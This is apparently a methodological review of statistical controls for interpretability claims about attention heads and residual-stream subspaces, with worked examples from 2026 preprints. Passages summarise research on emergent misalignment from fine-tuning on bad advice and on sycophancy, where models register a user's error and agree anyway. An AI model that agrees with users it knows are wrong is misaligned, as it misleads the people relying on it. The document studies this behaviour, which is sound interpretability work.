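| Subspace | Rank (number of dimensions) | Deleting that many dimensions anywhere does this much damage |
| Subspace | Layers and positions | The stream is fragile at those places |
| Subspace | Share of the activation removed | S simply holds a large part of the activation |

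*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), another single-author preprint, gives an example of a head control that works. In its experiment, a 51-million-parameter model had to recall a code word from earlier in the text.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Recall accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The four named heads | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
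| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four control heads did about as much general damage as removing the named four, but left recall intact. Without the column for ordinary text, a reader could suspect that the control heads did nothing in this model. Removing all 16 heads reduced recall only slightly more than removing the named four, so the other twelve contribute little to it.

Matching by layer can also be too strict. In OLMoE, a larger model, removing four induction heads lowered accuracy on a copying task from 4.80% to zero, and removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%. Xu attributes the second drop to the many other heads in those layers with related functions. If so, the control also removed part of the mechanism. A small gap between the effects of removing named and random heads can therefore mean either that the named heads matter no more than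 others or that the list of named heads is incomplete.

Matching controls for attention mass matters most when researchers choose heads by where they attend. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They selected sets of 100 heads that attend strongly to the relevant part of a picture, then blocked those heads from attending to the image. Blocking any heads that attend strongly to the image might have the same effects, so they compared these sets with random ones matched for layer and amount of attention to the image. The random sets did not account for any of the effects.

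When researchers compare a subspace with a control, they most often leave the share of the activation removed unmatched. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a preprint by an independent researcher, studied why fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical replies after a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and took the main directions of the difference in activations as a "persona" subspace. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting this subspace out of the residual stream at every step.

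| Subspace projected out during fine-tuning | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 27.5% |

The random projection left the rate at 0.993 of its original value, so it had about 0.7% of the effect of the persona projection. The 95% interval for the 0.993 figure is 0.924 to 1.070, so the random projection could have had up to 7.6% of that effect.

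This comparison shows that not every projection of this rank at these layers prevents misalignment, but deleting an equally large part of the activation might still do so. In a stream of 5,120 dimensions, a random eight-dimensional subspace holds on average 0.16% of an activation's squared length. Directions along which the activations are known to vary probably hold much more. Nadaf acknowledges that the control does not match this share. The mismatch matters in practice because the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice it was being trained on.

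Matching the share of variance is difficult. If S has four dimensions and holds 6% of the variance, a random subspace would need about 307 of the 5,120 dimensions to hold as much, so it would no longer match the rank. Four directions chosen from the leading principal components could match both rank and share, but deleting such directions tends to damage everything the model does. For a single direction, Mazaheri scaled the random removal to the same length, as described above. No control matches everything, so it is reasonable to run one that matches rank and one that matches share, and to require S to beat both.

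Some rival explanations are too specific to test with random directions. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the model's role as an assistant (mean cosine 0.565), so the projection might have worked by disturbing that role. Nadaf removed the assistant direction from the subspace and repeated the training, and the rate of misaligned replies was again 0.0%.

### Why one random draw is not enough

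Nadaf used a single random subspace, so the interval around the result reflects variation between prompts but not between random subspaces.

That variation can be large. Xu removed random heads from Pythia 1B, with the same number in each layer as an 11-head set selected for induction. The intact model copied correctly in 4.05% of cases. Accuracy rose to 36.05% after the first random removal, but averaged 8.02% across eight more random sets, with a range of 0.65% to 28.30%. The first set alone would have suggested that removing random heads makes the model nine times better at copying. Xu looked for a consistent mechanism behind the first result but found none.

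The low end of that range matters more for a claim about heads. One random set lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.65%, while the named set lowered it to zero. The named heads would have seemed barely special if that had been the only draw, and extraordinary if the first had been. In OLMo 1B, the same procedure gave accuracies between 0.75% and 1.95%, against an intact accuracy of 1.00%, so a single draw would not have been misleading there. A researcher cannot know which situation applies without making several draws.

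Kadir and Sonntag also found that none of the 12 sets of heads they had selected steered the model significantly better than random sets from the same layers. They forced each set to attend to the part of an image that held the right answer, then to a part that held a wrong one, and measured the difference in the probability of the right answer. This difference ranged from −0.303 to 0.173 for the selected sets and from −0.34 to 0.84 for single random sets. Earlier studies of such heads had compared them with one random draw each.

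Sometimes no useful control has the same number of heads in each layer as H, the set being tested. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* identifies a community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small whose removal destroys 94.7% of the induction gain, against a median of 1.9% for five random sets matched this way. In larger models, the corresponding community can hold more than half of a layer's heads. If H contains seven of a layer's twelve heads, only five are left, so a matched control has to reuse some heads from H. If H contains six, the other six are the only possible control for that layer. The paper therefore adds controls that match only the total number of heads, but these don't rule out the explanation that the effect depends on which layers the heads are in.

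A control can also damage the model so much that no comparison is possible, as random two-dimensional deletions did in GPT-Neo-125M. The researcher then needs a weaker intervention or a different model, because drawing more random subspaces doesn't help.

### The smallest possible p-value

With B random draws, of which k do at least as well as the named set, the Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

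The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the named set as one of the draws. If it were another random set, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest possible p-value, however large the effect.

| Random draws | Smallest possible p | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Nadaf's random subspace |
| 5 | 0.167 | Random head sets in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* |
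| 9 | 0.1 | Xu's random head sets in Pythia 1B |
| 20 | 0.048 | Most of Kadir and Sonntag's comparisons |
| 250 | 0.004 | Their two strongest settings |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Huang's audit |

A p-value of 0.167 means that five draws are too few to say how rare a gap like the one between 94.7% and 1.9% would be among random sets, not that the gap is unconvincing. An alternative is to report how many standard deviations separate the named set from the random ones. Kadir and Sonntag also do this, and put their two strongest sets 17 to 19 standard deviations above 250 random sets. This is risky with few draws. Xu's first random set lies 3.4 standard deviations above the average of the other eight. Under a normal distribution, that would happen by chance about once in 3,000 draws, so it is more likely that the distribution has a long tail.

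Whether extra random draws require new runs depends on what the researcher removes. Huang's 1,000 sets required no additional runs because she averaged single-head scores she already had. Testing a claim about heads acting together requires a new run for every random set.

The choice of random comparison matters as much as the number of draws. In GPT-2 small, 47% of head pairs are coupled significantly more strongly than they would be with randomly rotated weights, simply because training makes weights non-random. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* therefore selects connections by comparing each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind at the same distance in layers. For a joint claim, the equivalent is to draw random heads from the trained model and random subspaces from the part of the residual stream that activations occupy.

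### Correcting for the search

All these p-values assume that the researcher tested one set, so they don't hold if the researcher searched for the best one. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect, testing each head would still produce about seven results with p < 0.05, and the chance of at least one would exceed 99.9%. A search for a subspace can be even larger, since trying 30 layers, 5 token positions and 4 ranks gives 600 candidates.

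Three corrections for multiple tests are common. Bonferroni's divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, 0.05 becomes 0.00035, and a p-value that low requires at least 2,879 random draws. Holm's is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both limit the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those selected, which suits a large survey. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses it to select 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads at a rate of 5%, so about 53 may be false.

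The number of random sets limits how small a p-value can be, and therefore whether a result can pass a correction for multiple tests. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 settings and used Holm's correction. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which becomes 0.57 after multiplying by 12, so no setting could have passed. Passing required at least 239 sets. They drew 250 for the two settings that combined a request to find an object with attention read from the words of that request, and both passed with a corrected p-value of 0.048. Two other query-based settings also beat all their random sets but had too few sets to pass the correction.

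Using held-out data is a simpler solution. A researcher who chooses H and S on one half of the prompts and tests only that choice on the other half has one test to report. This works only once, because trying a second subspace on the held-out half after the first one fails restarts the search. Nadaf avoided the problem by saving the persona subspace before fine-tuning any model, although later choices of layer or threshold could still bring it back.

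When no held-out data is available, researchers can apply the same selection to the control. They compare the best of 600 candidate subspaces with the best of 600 random ones, rather than with a single random one, and repeat the random search many times. A selected subspace that beats only the average random one may do so because it was the best of many candidates.

### Five tests for a whole circuit

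Random comparisons can be used to test more than whether a set of heads is unusual. Shi and colleagues devised five tests of the claim that a circuit performs a task. The first three, whose results appear earlier, compare a circuit with an ideal, and the other two compare it with random circuits.

The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit alone outscores the full model in 40% to 60% of comparisons. The Mary and John circuit outscored the full model in 24% of comparisons, the code documentation circuit in 10%, the circuit for comparing years in 7% and the circuit for repeating text in 3%, so all four failed the test.

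Shi and colleagues tested whether the full model's scores are independent of those of the model without the circuit. They shuffled one list of scores many times and checked whether the real pairing showed more dependence than the shuffled ones. Of the four circuits from trained models, only the one for repeating text passed (p = 0.669). The paper's p-value of 0.000 for the year circuit is impossible under the formula above. It results from dividing by the number of shuffles without adding one.

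The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. Removing any connection changes the score at least slightly, so the test needs a reference for a negligible change. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the path's connections, and recorded the change, repeating this at least 1,000 times per circuit. A connection counts as unnecessary unless removing it has a larger effect than 90% of these random-path removals. They tested every connection and applied a Bonferroni correction.

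Unlike a comparison with random heads, these three tests use the null hypothesis that the circuit meets the ideal. A circuit passes when the test does not reject that hypothesis, so a small or noisy dataset makes passing easier. The dataset for repeating text had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real departure from the ideal.

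The two flexible tests reverse this, so a circuit passes only if the evidence supports it. Sufficiency requires the circuit to reproduce the full model's scores more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. If it is compared with 100 random circuits, it must outperform at least 96 of them to establish this with 95% confidence. The researcher can make the test harder by allowing larger random circuits. Partial necessity requires that knocking out the named circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one of the same size.

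| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Sufficiency: beats random circuits with | Partial necessity: against the rest of the model | Partial necessity: against the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – | – |
| Repeating text | Fail | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model | Pass | Pass |
| Code documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 30% of the model | Pass | Fail |
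| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Pass | Pass |
| Comparing years | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Pass | Pass |

The last two columns differ in where the random circuits come from. The caption of the paper's summary table appears to swap passes and failures, so the entries here follow the paper's text. That text is inconsistent about the code documentation circuit, which is minimal according to the main part, but has fewer than half of its connections significant according to an appendix. For the circuits that clearly failed, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary and John circuit and about half from the year circuit without making either less faithful to the model.

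In the partial necessity test on the Mary-and-John and year circuits, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were zero. This may be because replacing everything gives the model's answer to the corrupted prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit leaves other components that push towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

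### Crossing named and random parts

The controls so far test heads or a subspace separately, but a joint claim needs a control for the pair. Even if H has a larger effect than random heads and S has a larger effect than random subspaces, the two could matter for separate reasons, or removing S could make the model so fragile that removing any heads as well would break it.

A crossed design tests every combination of named and random parts. In this invented example, the intact model's logit difference is 6, and each entry is the drop in that difference after the removals in its row and column. Entries for random parts are averages over many draws.

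| Heads removed | No subspace removed | Random subspace removed | S removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Random heads | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| H | 2.0 | 2.2 | 5.2 |

After H has been removed, removing S adds 3.2 to the drop, while removing a random subspace adds 0.2. After S has been removed, removing H adds 2.8, while removing random heads adds 0.4. Each named part therefore has an effect that the other doesn't account for and that is larger than the effect of a random part.

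The interactions show how the two parts are related:

- H with S: 5.2 − 2.0 − 2.4 = 0.8
- H with a random subspace: 2.2 − 2.0 − 0.2 = 0
- random heads with S: 2.8 − 0.3 − 2.4 = 0.1
- random heads with a random subspace: 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0

H and S partly back each other up, and hardly any of this backup appears when either is paired with a random partner. If removing random heads together with S had caused a drop of 3.5 instead of 2.8, their interaction would also be 0.8, the same as for H and S. H and S would each still exceed its own control by the same margin, but the positive interaction would reflect the model's fragility without S rather than a particular relation between S and H.

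The p-values follow from the same formula. If 3 of 199 random head sets paired with S have an interaction of at least 0.8, then p = 4/200 = 0.02. If 1 of 199 random subspaces paired with H does, then p = 2/200 = 0.01. The claim requires both comparisons to succeed, so the researcher reports the larger value, 0.02. The researcher doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because requiring both to pass makes a false success less likely. Including the single removals and 199 pairs that are random on both sides, the design takes 999 runs over the prompts. This is practical when measuring a logit difference, but takes a lot of compute when another model has to judge whole replies.

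If the claim predicts that H and S work in series, the researcher counts the random pairs whose interaction is at least as negative as the interaction between H and S. A claim that they contribute independently predicts an interaction of zero, but a large p-value does not establish that the interaction is zero. The researcher has to state a tolerance in advance, as Shi and colleagues did for equivalence, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it, for example between −0.3 and 0.3.

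The random heads should also write about as much into the subspace S as the heads H do, and the random subspaces should contain about as much of what H writes as S does. Overlap between heads and subspace makes the interaction more negative, so without this matching, the random pairs would differ from the named pair simply because their overlap differs.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* identifies both heads and a subspace for the same behaviour, as such a test requires. Its main experiments remove them separately. In GPT-2 small, removing the 30 heads destroys 94.7% of the induction gain, and removing the two-dimensional subspace destroys 92.3%. Removing both at full strength would push the metric to its floor, a loss of about 100%. Because the separate losses add up to 187%, the interaction would be about −87 percentage points whatever the mechanism.

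Weaker removals would avoid this. Suppose the researcher scaled each one down until it destroyed 30% of the gain. Independent contributions would give a combined loss of 60%. A signal that passed through both parts in turn and lost 30% at each would fall by 51%. Distinguishing 60% from 51% would take more prompts and random draws than showing that either removal matters by itself.

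## Whether the effect is specific and transfers to other prompts

Removing a set of heads can do more damage than removing any matched control set even if the heads serve many tasks, as Huang's copying heads in GPT-2 small may. If every task depends on the same 20 of a model's 1,000 heads, removing any five of those 20 would do more damage on any task than removing nearly all random sets of five, because about 90% of random sets contain none of the 20. Detecting this requires comparing the named heads with parts of the model that matter for some other task.

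### Removing another task's circuit

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this comparison for six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, evaluating logical expressions, the Mary and John task, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each task, they scored every attention head and MLP block by attribution on each of 1,000 examples. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and measured accuracy on held-out examples.

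Let Δ_A(C) be the accuracy lost on task A after removing circuit C. The specificity gap for task A is

Δ_A(C_A) − the average of Δ_A(C_B) over the other five tasks B.

With the attribution method EAP-IG, the gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points. Yet disabling these circuits did far more damage than disabling random components of the same number and type, with an average difference of 56% of the intact model's accuracy. With a second method, RelP, the gap was 5.4 points, but the difference from random components was only 11%.

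The gap was low because any two tasks' EAP-IG circuits shared, on average, 56% of their combined components. Heads were a minority of the shared components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, so removing any task's circuit removed half of the model's 28 MLP blocks. That may be enough to reduce accuracy on every task to its floor, which would hide any difference between circuits. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about sets of heads. The three shared heads do look general-purpose, since one attends mainly to the start-of-text marker and the other two attend to whichever tokens the task requires.

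Li and Subramani's circuits were more specific when built from smaller units. With individual MLP neurons, the gap rose to 27–29 points. But a task's circuit then covered only about 4% of the neurons that mattered on a typical example, so it hardly described how the model does the task in general. They also say their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space. A subspace S could therefore be specific to a behaviour even if no set of whole heads is.

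### Different circuits for the same computation

Different tasks can yield nearly the same circuit. The choice of method affected which components were included more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied the input instead. They gave five Pythia models prompts made up of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again. The correct continuation was the target word. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from all four together. For each model in each of these five conditions, the researchers searched for a circuit three times with fresh words, which gave 75 circuits. The search removed connections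 between components one by one, as long as the output barely changed.

In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections. Two searches within the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference between circuits came from the search itself. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

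The circuits also worked on each other's inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 in the condition where they had found the extra connections, and by 0.733 in the others. Across the five models, the gain in the other conditions was 81–97% as large as in the original condition. Connections found in at least three conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy, except in the smallest model, which was poor at the task.

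To check whether the test could detect a lack of transfer, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that requires copying from the prompt and one that requires a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other, so the test could detect it.

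These results are evidence against claims that H is the only head set for a behaviour, but much weaker evidence against the core of a well-chosen list. All conditions shared 85–100% of the connections of the previous-token and induction heads, which do the copying. The connections that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. Two groups that publish different head sets for one behaviour may therefore have found the same mechanism. They can check by testing each set on the other group's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only what turns up in most of them.

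Testing whole heads can hide how incomplete a circuit is. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, not just those the search had selected, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. A set of heads can therefore pass a sufficiency test by using connections that the search did not identify. The study covers only one family of models. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer.

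### Four kinds of evidence about a head

In the copying study, every prompt required the same computation. It is harder to show that a head carries a particular computation into a prompt that asks for another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a single-author preprint, distinguishes four properties that researchers often treat as evidence for one claim:

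- necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour
- decodability: a simple classifier can read the task from the head's output
- same-prompt repair: putting the head's original output back undoes the damage from removing it
- cross-prompt transfer: copying the head's output from a prompt that asks for one computation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model perform the first

Quirke studied instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from five families: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times. Qwen's results on time questions show that a head can have the first three properties without the fourth.

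In a test of necessity, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The most affected other task family lost 0.486 nats, a factor of 1.6. This comparison removes the same heads across different tasks, whereas Li and Subramani compared different circuits on the same task. The result can depend on the metric. Qwen's leading arithmetic head also looked selective in log-probability, but removing it spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic answers and 10.0% of answers in another family.

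In Qwen, a classifier could identify which family a question belonged to with 77–91% accuracy from the outputs of the five heads selected for a family. Random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so being able to read the task from a head was no reason to single it out.

**Same-prompt repair.** The leading time head, L0H0, has most of its effect while the model reads the question. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 0.06. For all five heads together, the figures were closer, at 0.72 over the whole prompt and 0.48 at the answer positions, partly because one of the heads matters only during the answer.

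Quirke copied L0H0's output from a question that requires adding hours into a matched question that requires subtracting them. This made the source question's answer 3.4 times as likely (a log-probability increase of 1.209 nats). By itself, this looks as if the head carried addition into the new prompt.

### What each control rules out

Suppose the target question is "What time is it 3 hours before 7:00?", with the answer 4:00, and the source question asks for 3 hours after 7:00. The controls replace what the researcher copies into the target:

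| Control | Example of a source | Meaning of an equally large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | 2 hours before 8:00 (6:00) | The patch moves the source's context, not its operation |
| Same answer | 3 hours after 1:00 (4:00) | The patch moves the answer or a broad state |
| Same prompt | The target question itself | The patching code disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any change this large would do |

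In the same-computation control, the source and target questions require the same operation, so there is no new operation to transfer. Yet the source answer rose by 1.338 nats, more than in the actual test. Copying all five heads also raised it more in the control (1.600 nats) than in the test (1.328 nats). Impossible answers and answers in the wrong format rose as well. Quirke concludes that the patch moved the general context of the source question rather than addition.

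This is also plausible because L0H0 is in the first layer, where it can read only the embeddings of individual tokens. It could pass on the word "after", but no earlier component has computed which operation the question requires. Some doubt remains because the source answer gained 1.489 nats relative to the correct answer, so the patch did not raise all answers equally, and Quirke reports no such margin for the control.

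Heads in the other models did no better:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, properties of numbers | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

In the last row, the source answer gained 0.236 nats relative to the correct one, but it gained 0.279 nats when source and target asked for the same relation. Patching Mistral's five comparison heads together from a source with the same answer as the target lowered the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 72.5% to 60.0%. This patch should have left the right answer in place, so it evidently disturbed the model in a general way.

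Some of the near-zero effects are less informative. Quirke counts a transfer only if the top answer changes. Removing L0H5 from Llama lowers the probability of the right answer by only about 11%, so this head could hardly change the top answer, whatever it carries.

Quirke tested a head and a subspace together, as a joint claim does, using a few singular directions in the output of Qwen's head L14H15. These directions respond to questions about order, such as which number is largest or which date comes first. Taking the head's output along these directions on a source prompt and adding it to the residual stream at layer 18 raised the source answer by 0.222 nats, and stronger additions had larger effects. But the addition changed none of the answers in ten close cases, and same-answer controls could have comparable effects.

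The transfer test with its full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family, including every model and every family at least once. Each family has only 25 questions in fixed templates, and the confidence intervals for the head results are incomplete. Quirke did not test whether MLP layers or larger groups of heads carry a transferable state, and does not claim that no such state exists.

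### Function vectors

Some heads do write something that works in other prompts. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lists of paired examples, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word to complete. They then extracted a vector for each task:

1. Average each head's write at the last token over many prompts for the task.
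2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Insert the average in place of the head's write and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Average this rise over all tasks, and keep the set A of the ten best heads out of 448.
4. For task t, add up the average writes h̄ of these heads: v_t = Σ_{h∈A} h̄_t.

Adding v_t to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model often made it perform the task. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8% on prompts with shuffled examples, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with only the query. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, where Todd and colleagues used 100 heads, accuracy on prompts with only the query rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten unshuffled examples.

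Adding the selected heads' output worked better than adding the whole residual stream. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the entire stream to GPT-J instead, accuracy on prompts without examples reached only 9.5%.

The same ten heads are used for every task, because the ranking averages over tasks, but the vector they write differs between tasks. Removing these heads would probably damage many tasks, so a specificity test on the heads alone could fail even though each vector triggers a particular task. A claim about both heads and directions can therefore be more informative here than a list of heads.

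### Supplying a task and overriding one

These results don't contradict Quirke's, partly because the prompts differ. A prompt with only a query word doesn't specify a task, so the vector only has to supply one. Quirke calls this "writing", as opposed to overriding a computation that the prompt already specifies. To override that computation, the inserted state has to compete with an explicit instruction that the model's other heads can still read.

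Suppose a patch adds 3 to the model's score for addition. If the prompt names no operation, the model adds. If the prompt asks for subtraction, giving subtraction a score of 4, the model subtracts, even though the patch carries the same information in both cases. A patch's failure to override the prompt's instruction therefore does not show that the patched state lacks the computation.

Quirke found that a function vector in Qwen raised success on an underspecified comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the success rate was zero with or without the vector. The first result shows that the method can detect a transferable state when the prompt is underspecified, but not that it can detect one that has to override an explicit request.

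To check overriding separately, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer three times to add or subtract modulo 10. One of the three models stored the operation compactly in the residual stream. In that model, adding the direction for the other operation changed the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two models had no compact state, so Quirke could not test the method on them. The successful test was also on the residual stream of a toy model, not on attention heads in a large one.

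Quirke then tried to override the operation inside longer expressions in Qwen, such as (a + b) × c. The vector that separates addition from subtraction was easy to read from the residual stream, but adding it to the stream produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials from addition to subtraction and 0 of 32 from subtraction to addition. The true rate could still be as high as 10.9% for each switch. For one of the two switches, the intervention hardly changed the output, and no control showed that a change at that layer could switch the operation.

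Writing and overriding are not sharply distinct. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to a prompt that described the next word as a synonym, GPT-J gave the antonym 52.7% of the time, up from 2.4%. In a sense, the vector overrode the prompt's request, but GPT-J is not trained to follow instructions, so the wording may have influenced its answer only weakly.

The two studies also chose their heads differently. Quirke selected heads whose removal did damage, while Todd and colleagues selected heads whose average writes made the right answer more likely in another prompt, which is itself a form of transfer test. Later work suggests that this choice matters. Quirke cites *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which distinguishes the heads that write function vectors from induction heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and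 Stevenson, 2026), which Quirke also cites, finds that the heads with causal effects are largely distinct from those that encode a concept the same way across contexts. A researcher who selects H by ablation therefore has little reason to assume that its writes will transfer the behaviour to another prompt.

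## Sycophancy and lying: shared heads, different directions

A model that agrees with a user who calls Sydney the capital of Australia may have missed the error, or it may have registered the error and agreed anyway. In the single-author preprint *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues for the second explanation with a joint claim about attention heads and directions in the residual stream. The same set of heads responds to false claims whether the model is judging a statement in isolation or a user is asserting it. Agreement on opinions uses many of the same heads but a different direction. Pandey tested this on twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

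### Choosing the shared heads

For each task, Pandey compared two sets of prompts:

| Task | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user states a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" | The user states the right answer and asks the same |
| Factual lying | The model must judge a false statement | The model must judge a true statement |
| Instructed lying | An instruction to lie and assert a wrong answer | An instruction to answer truthfully |
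| Opinion | Agreement with a contested claim, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza | Disagreement with such a claim |

The task names "sycophancy" and "factual lying" are somewhat misleading. The sycophancy prompts differ in whether the user is right, regardless of how the model replies, and the factual lying prompts contain no lie. Both tasks compare wrong answers with right ones. If a model has heads that respond to wrong answers, we would expect them to rank highly on both tasks.

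The ranking uses the write-norm difference. With r̄ for a head's average value output before it passes through the head's slice of W_O, the score of head h is

w_h = ‖W_O^h (r̄_first − r̄_second)‖.

In a model with N heads, Pandey takes the top K = √N heads (rounded up) for each task and counts how many appear in both lists. Two random lists would share K²/N heads on average, or about one. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so K is 15, and the lists for sycophancy and factual lying share 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranges from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In the eight models where Pandey shuffled heads within each layer, the overlap was still far above chance, so the layers the heads come from don't fully explain it.

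A head belongs to the shared circuit if it meets four criteria:

1. It is in the top K for both tasks.
2. Its writes on the two tasks point in similar directions, compared with a permutation test.
3. Activation patching or path patching confirms its effect.
4. It affects behaviour, which Pandey assesses separately.

In practice, the first criterion seems to determine the set. The interventions use 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 24 in Mistral-7B and 51 in Llama-3.3-70B, which match the sizes of the overlaps. Pandey did not compute the directions of individual heads in Llama-3.3-70B, and patched heads one by one only in three models of up to 8 billion parameters.

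The choice of criterion can change how many heads the two tasks share. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lists based on write norm share 21 of 32 heads, but those based on patching share only 3 of 15. That is more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but most of the heads differ. The cosines between a head's writes on the two tasks average 0.44 in this model, and some are negative. The overlap and cosines are much higher in Gemma-2-2B, with 10 of 15 heads shared under patching and an average cosine of 0.81.

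Path patching provides stronger evidence of a common mechanism. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects on sycophancy and on factual lying correlate at 0.993. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the correlations are between 0.988 and 0.995. These are Pearson correlations, which a few large values can dominate. If five connections have large, similar effects on both tasks and the other 270 have almost none, the correlation will be close to 1 even if the small effects rank differently on the two tasks.

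### How specific the overlap is

Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, also share heads with sycophancy, at 4–7 times chance, which Pandey contrasts with 12–25 times for tasks that involve correctness. These multiples can be compared only within one model, because two identical lists of heads would exceed chance by a factor of about the square root of the model's number of heads, which is 14 in Gemma-2-2B and 71 in a 70-billion-parameter model. A cleaner comparison uses only Gemma-2-2B, where a question-answering task that involves correctness shares 13 of 15 heads with sycophancy, and a version without the correctness judgment shares 5.

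Instructed lying fits the claim less well. In Gemma-2-2B it shares 6 of 15 heads with sycophancy, or 5.5 times chance, which is within the range for sentiment and topic. The shared fraction is 27% in Gemma-2-9B and 25% in Phi-4, and reaches 74% only in Qwen3-8B. "The same head set" therefore accurately describes only some models.

A high overlap can also arise without any shared content. Pandey excluded Gemma-3-27B from the analysis of individual heads because its first-layer heads write vectors about 100 times as long as the others. The lists for that model still shared 8 of 15 heads, about 70 times the overlap expected by chance, although the average cosine between the writes was 0.06.

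### Silencing the shared heads

Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help the model disagree with users who are wrong.

Pandey repeated the removal with random heads whose output matrices have the same norm. The table shows the change in the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing. A positive value means more agreement with a user who is wrong.

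| Model | Shared heads removed | Change, shared heads | Change, norm-matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

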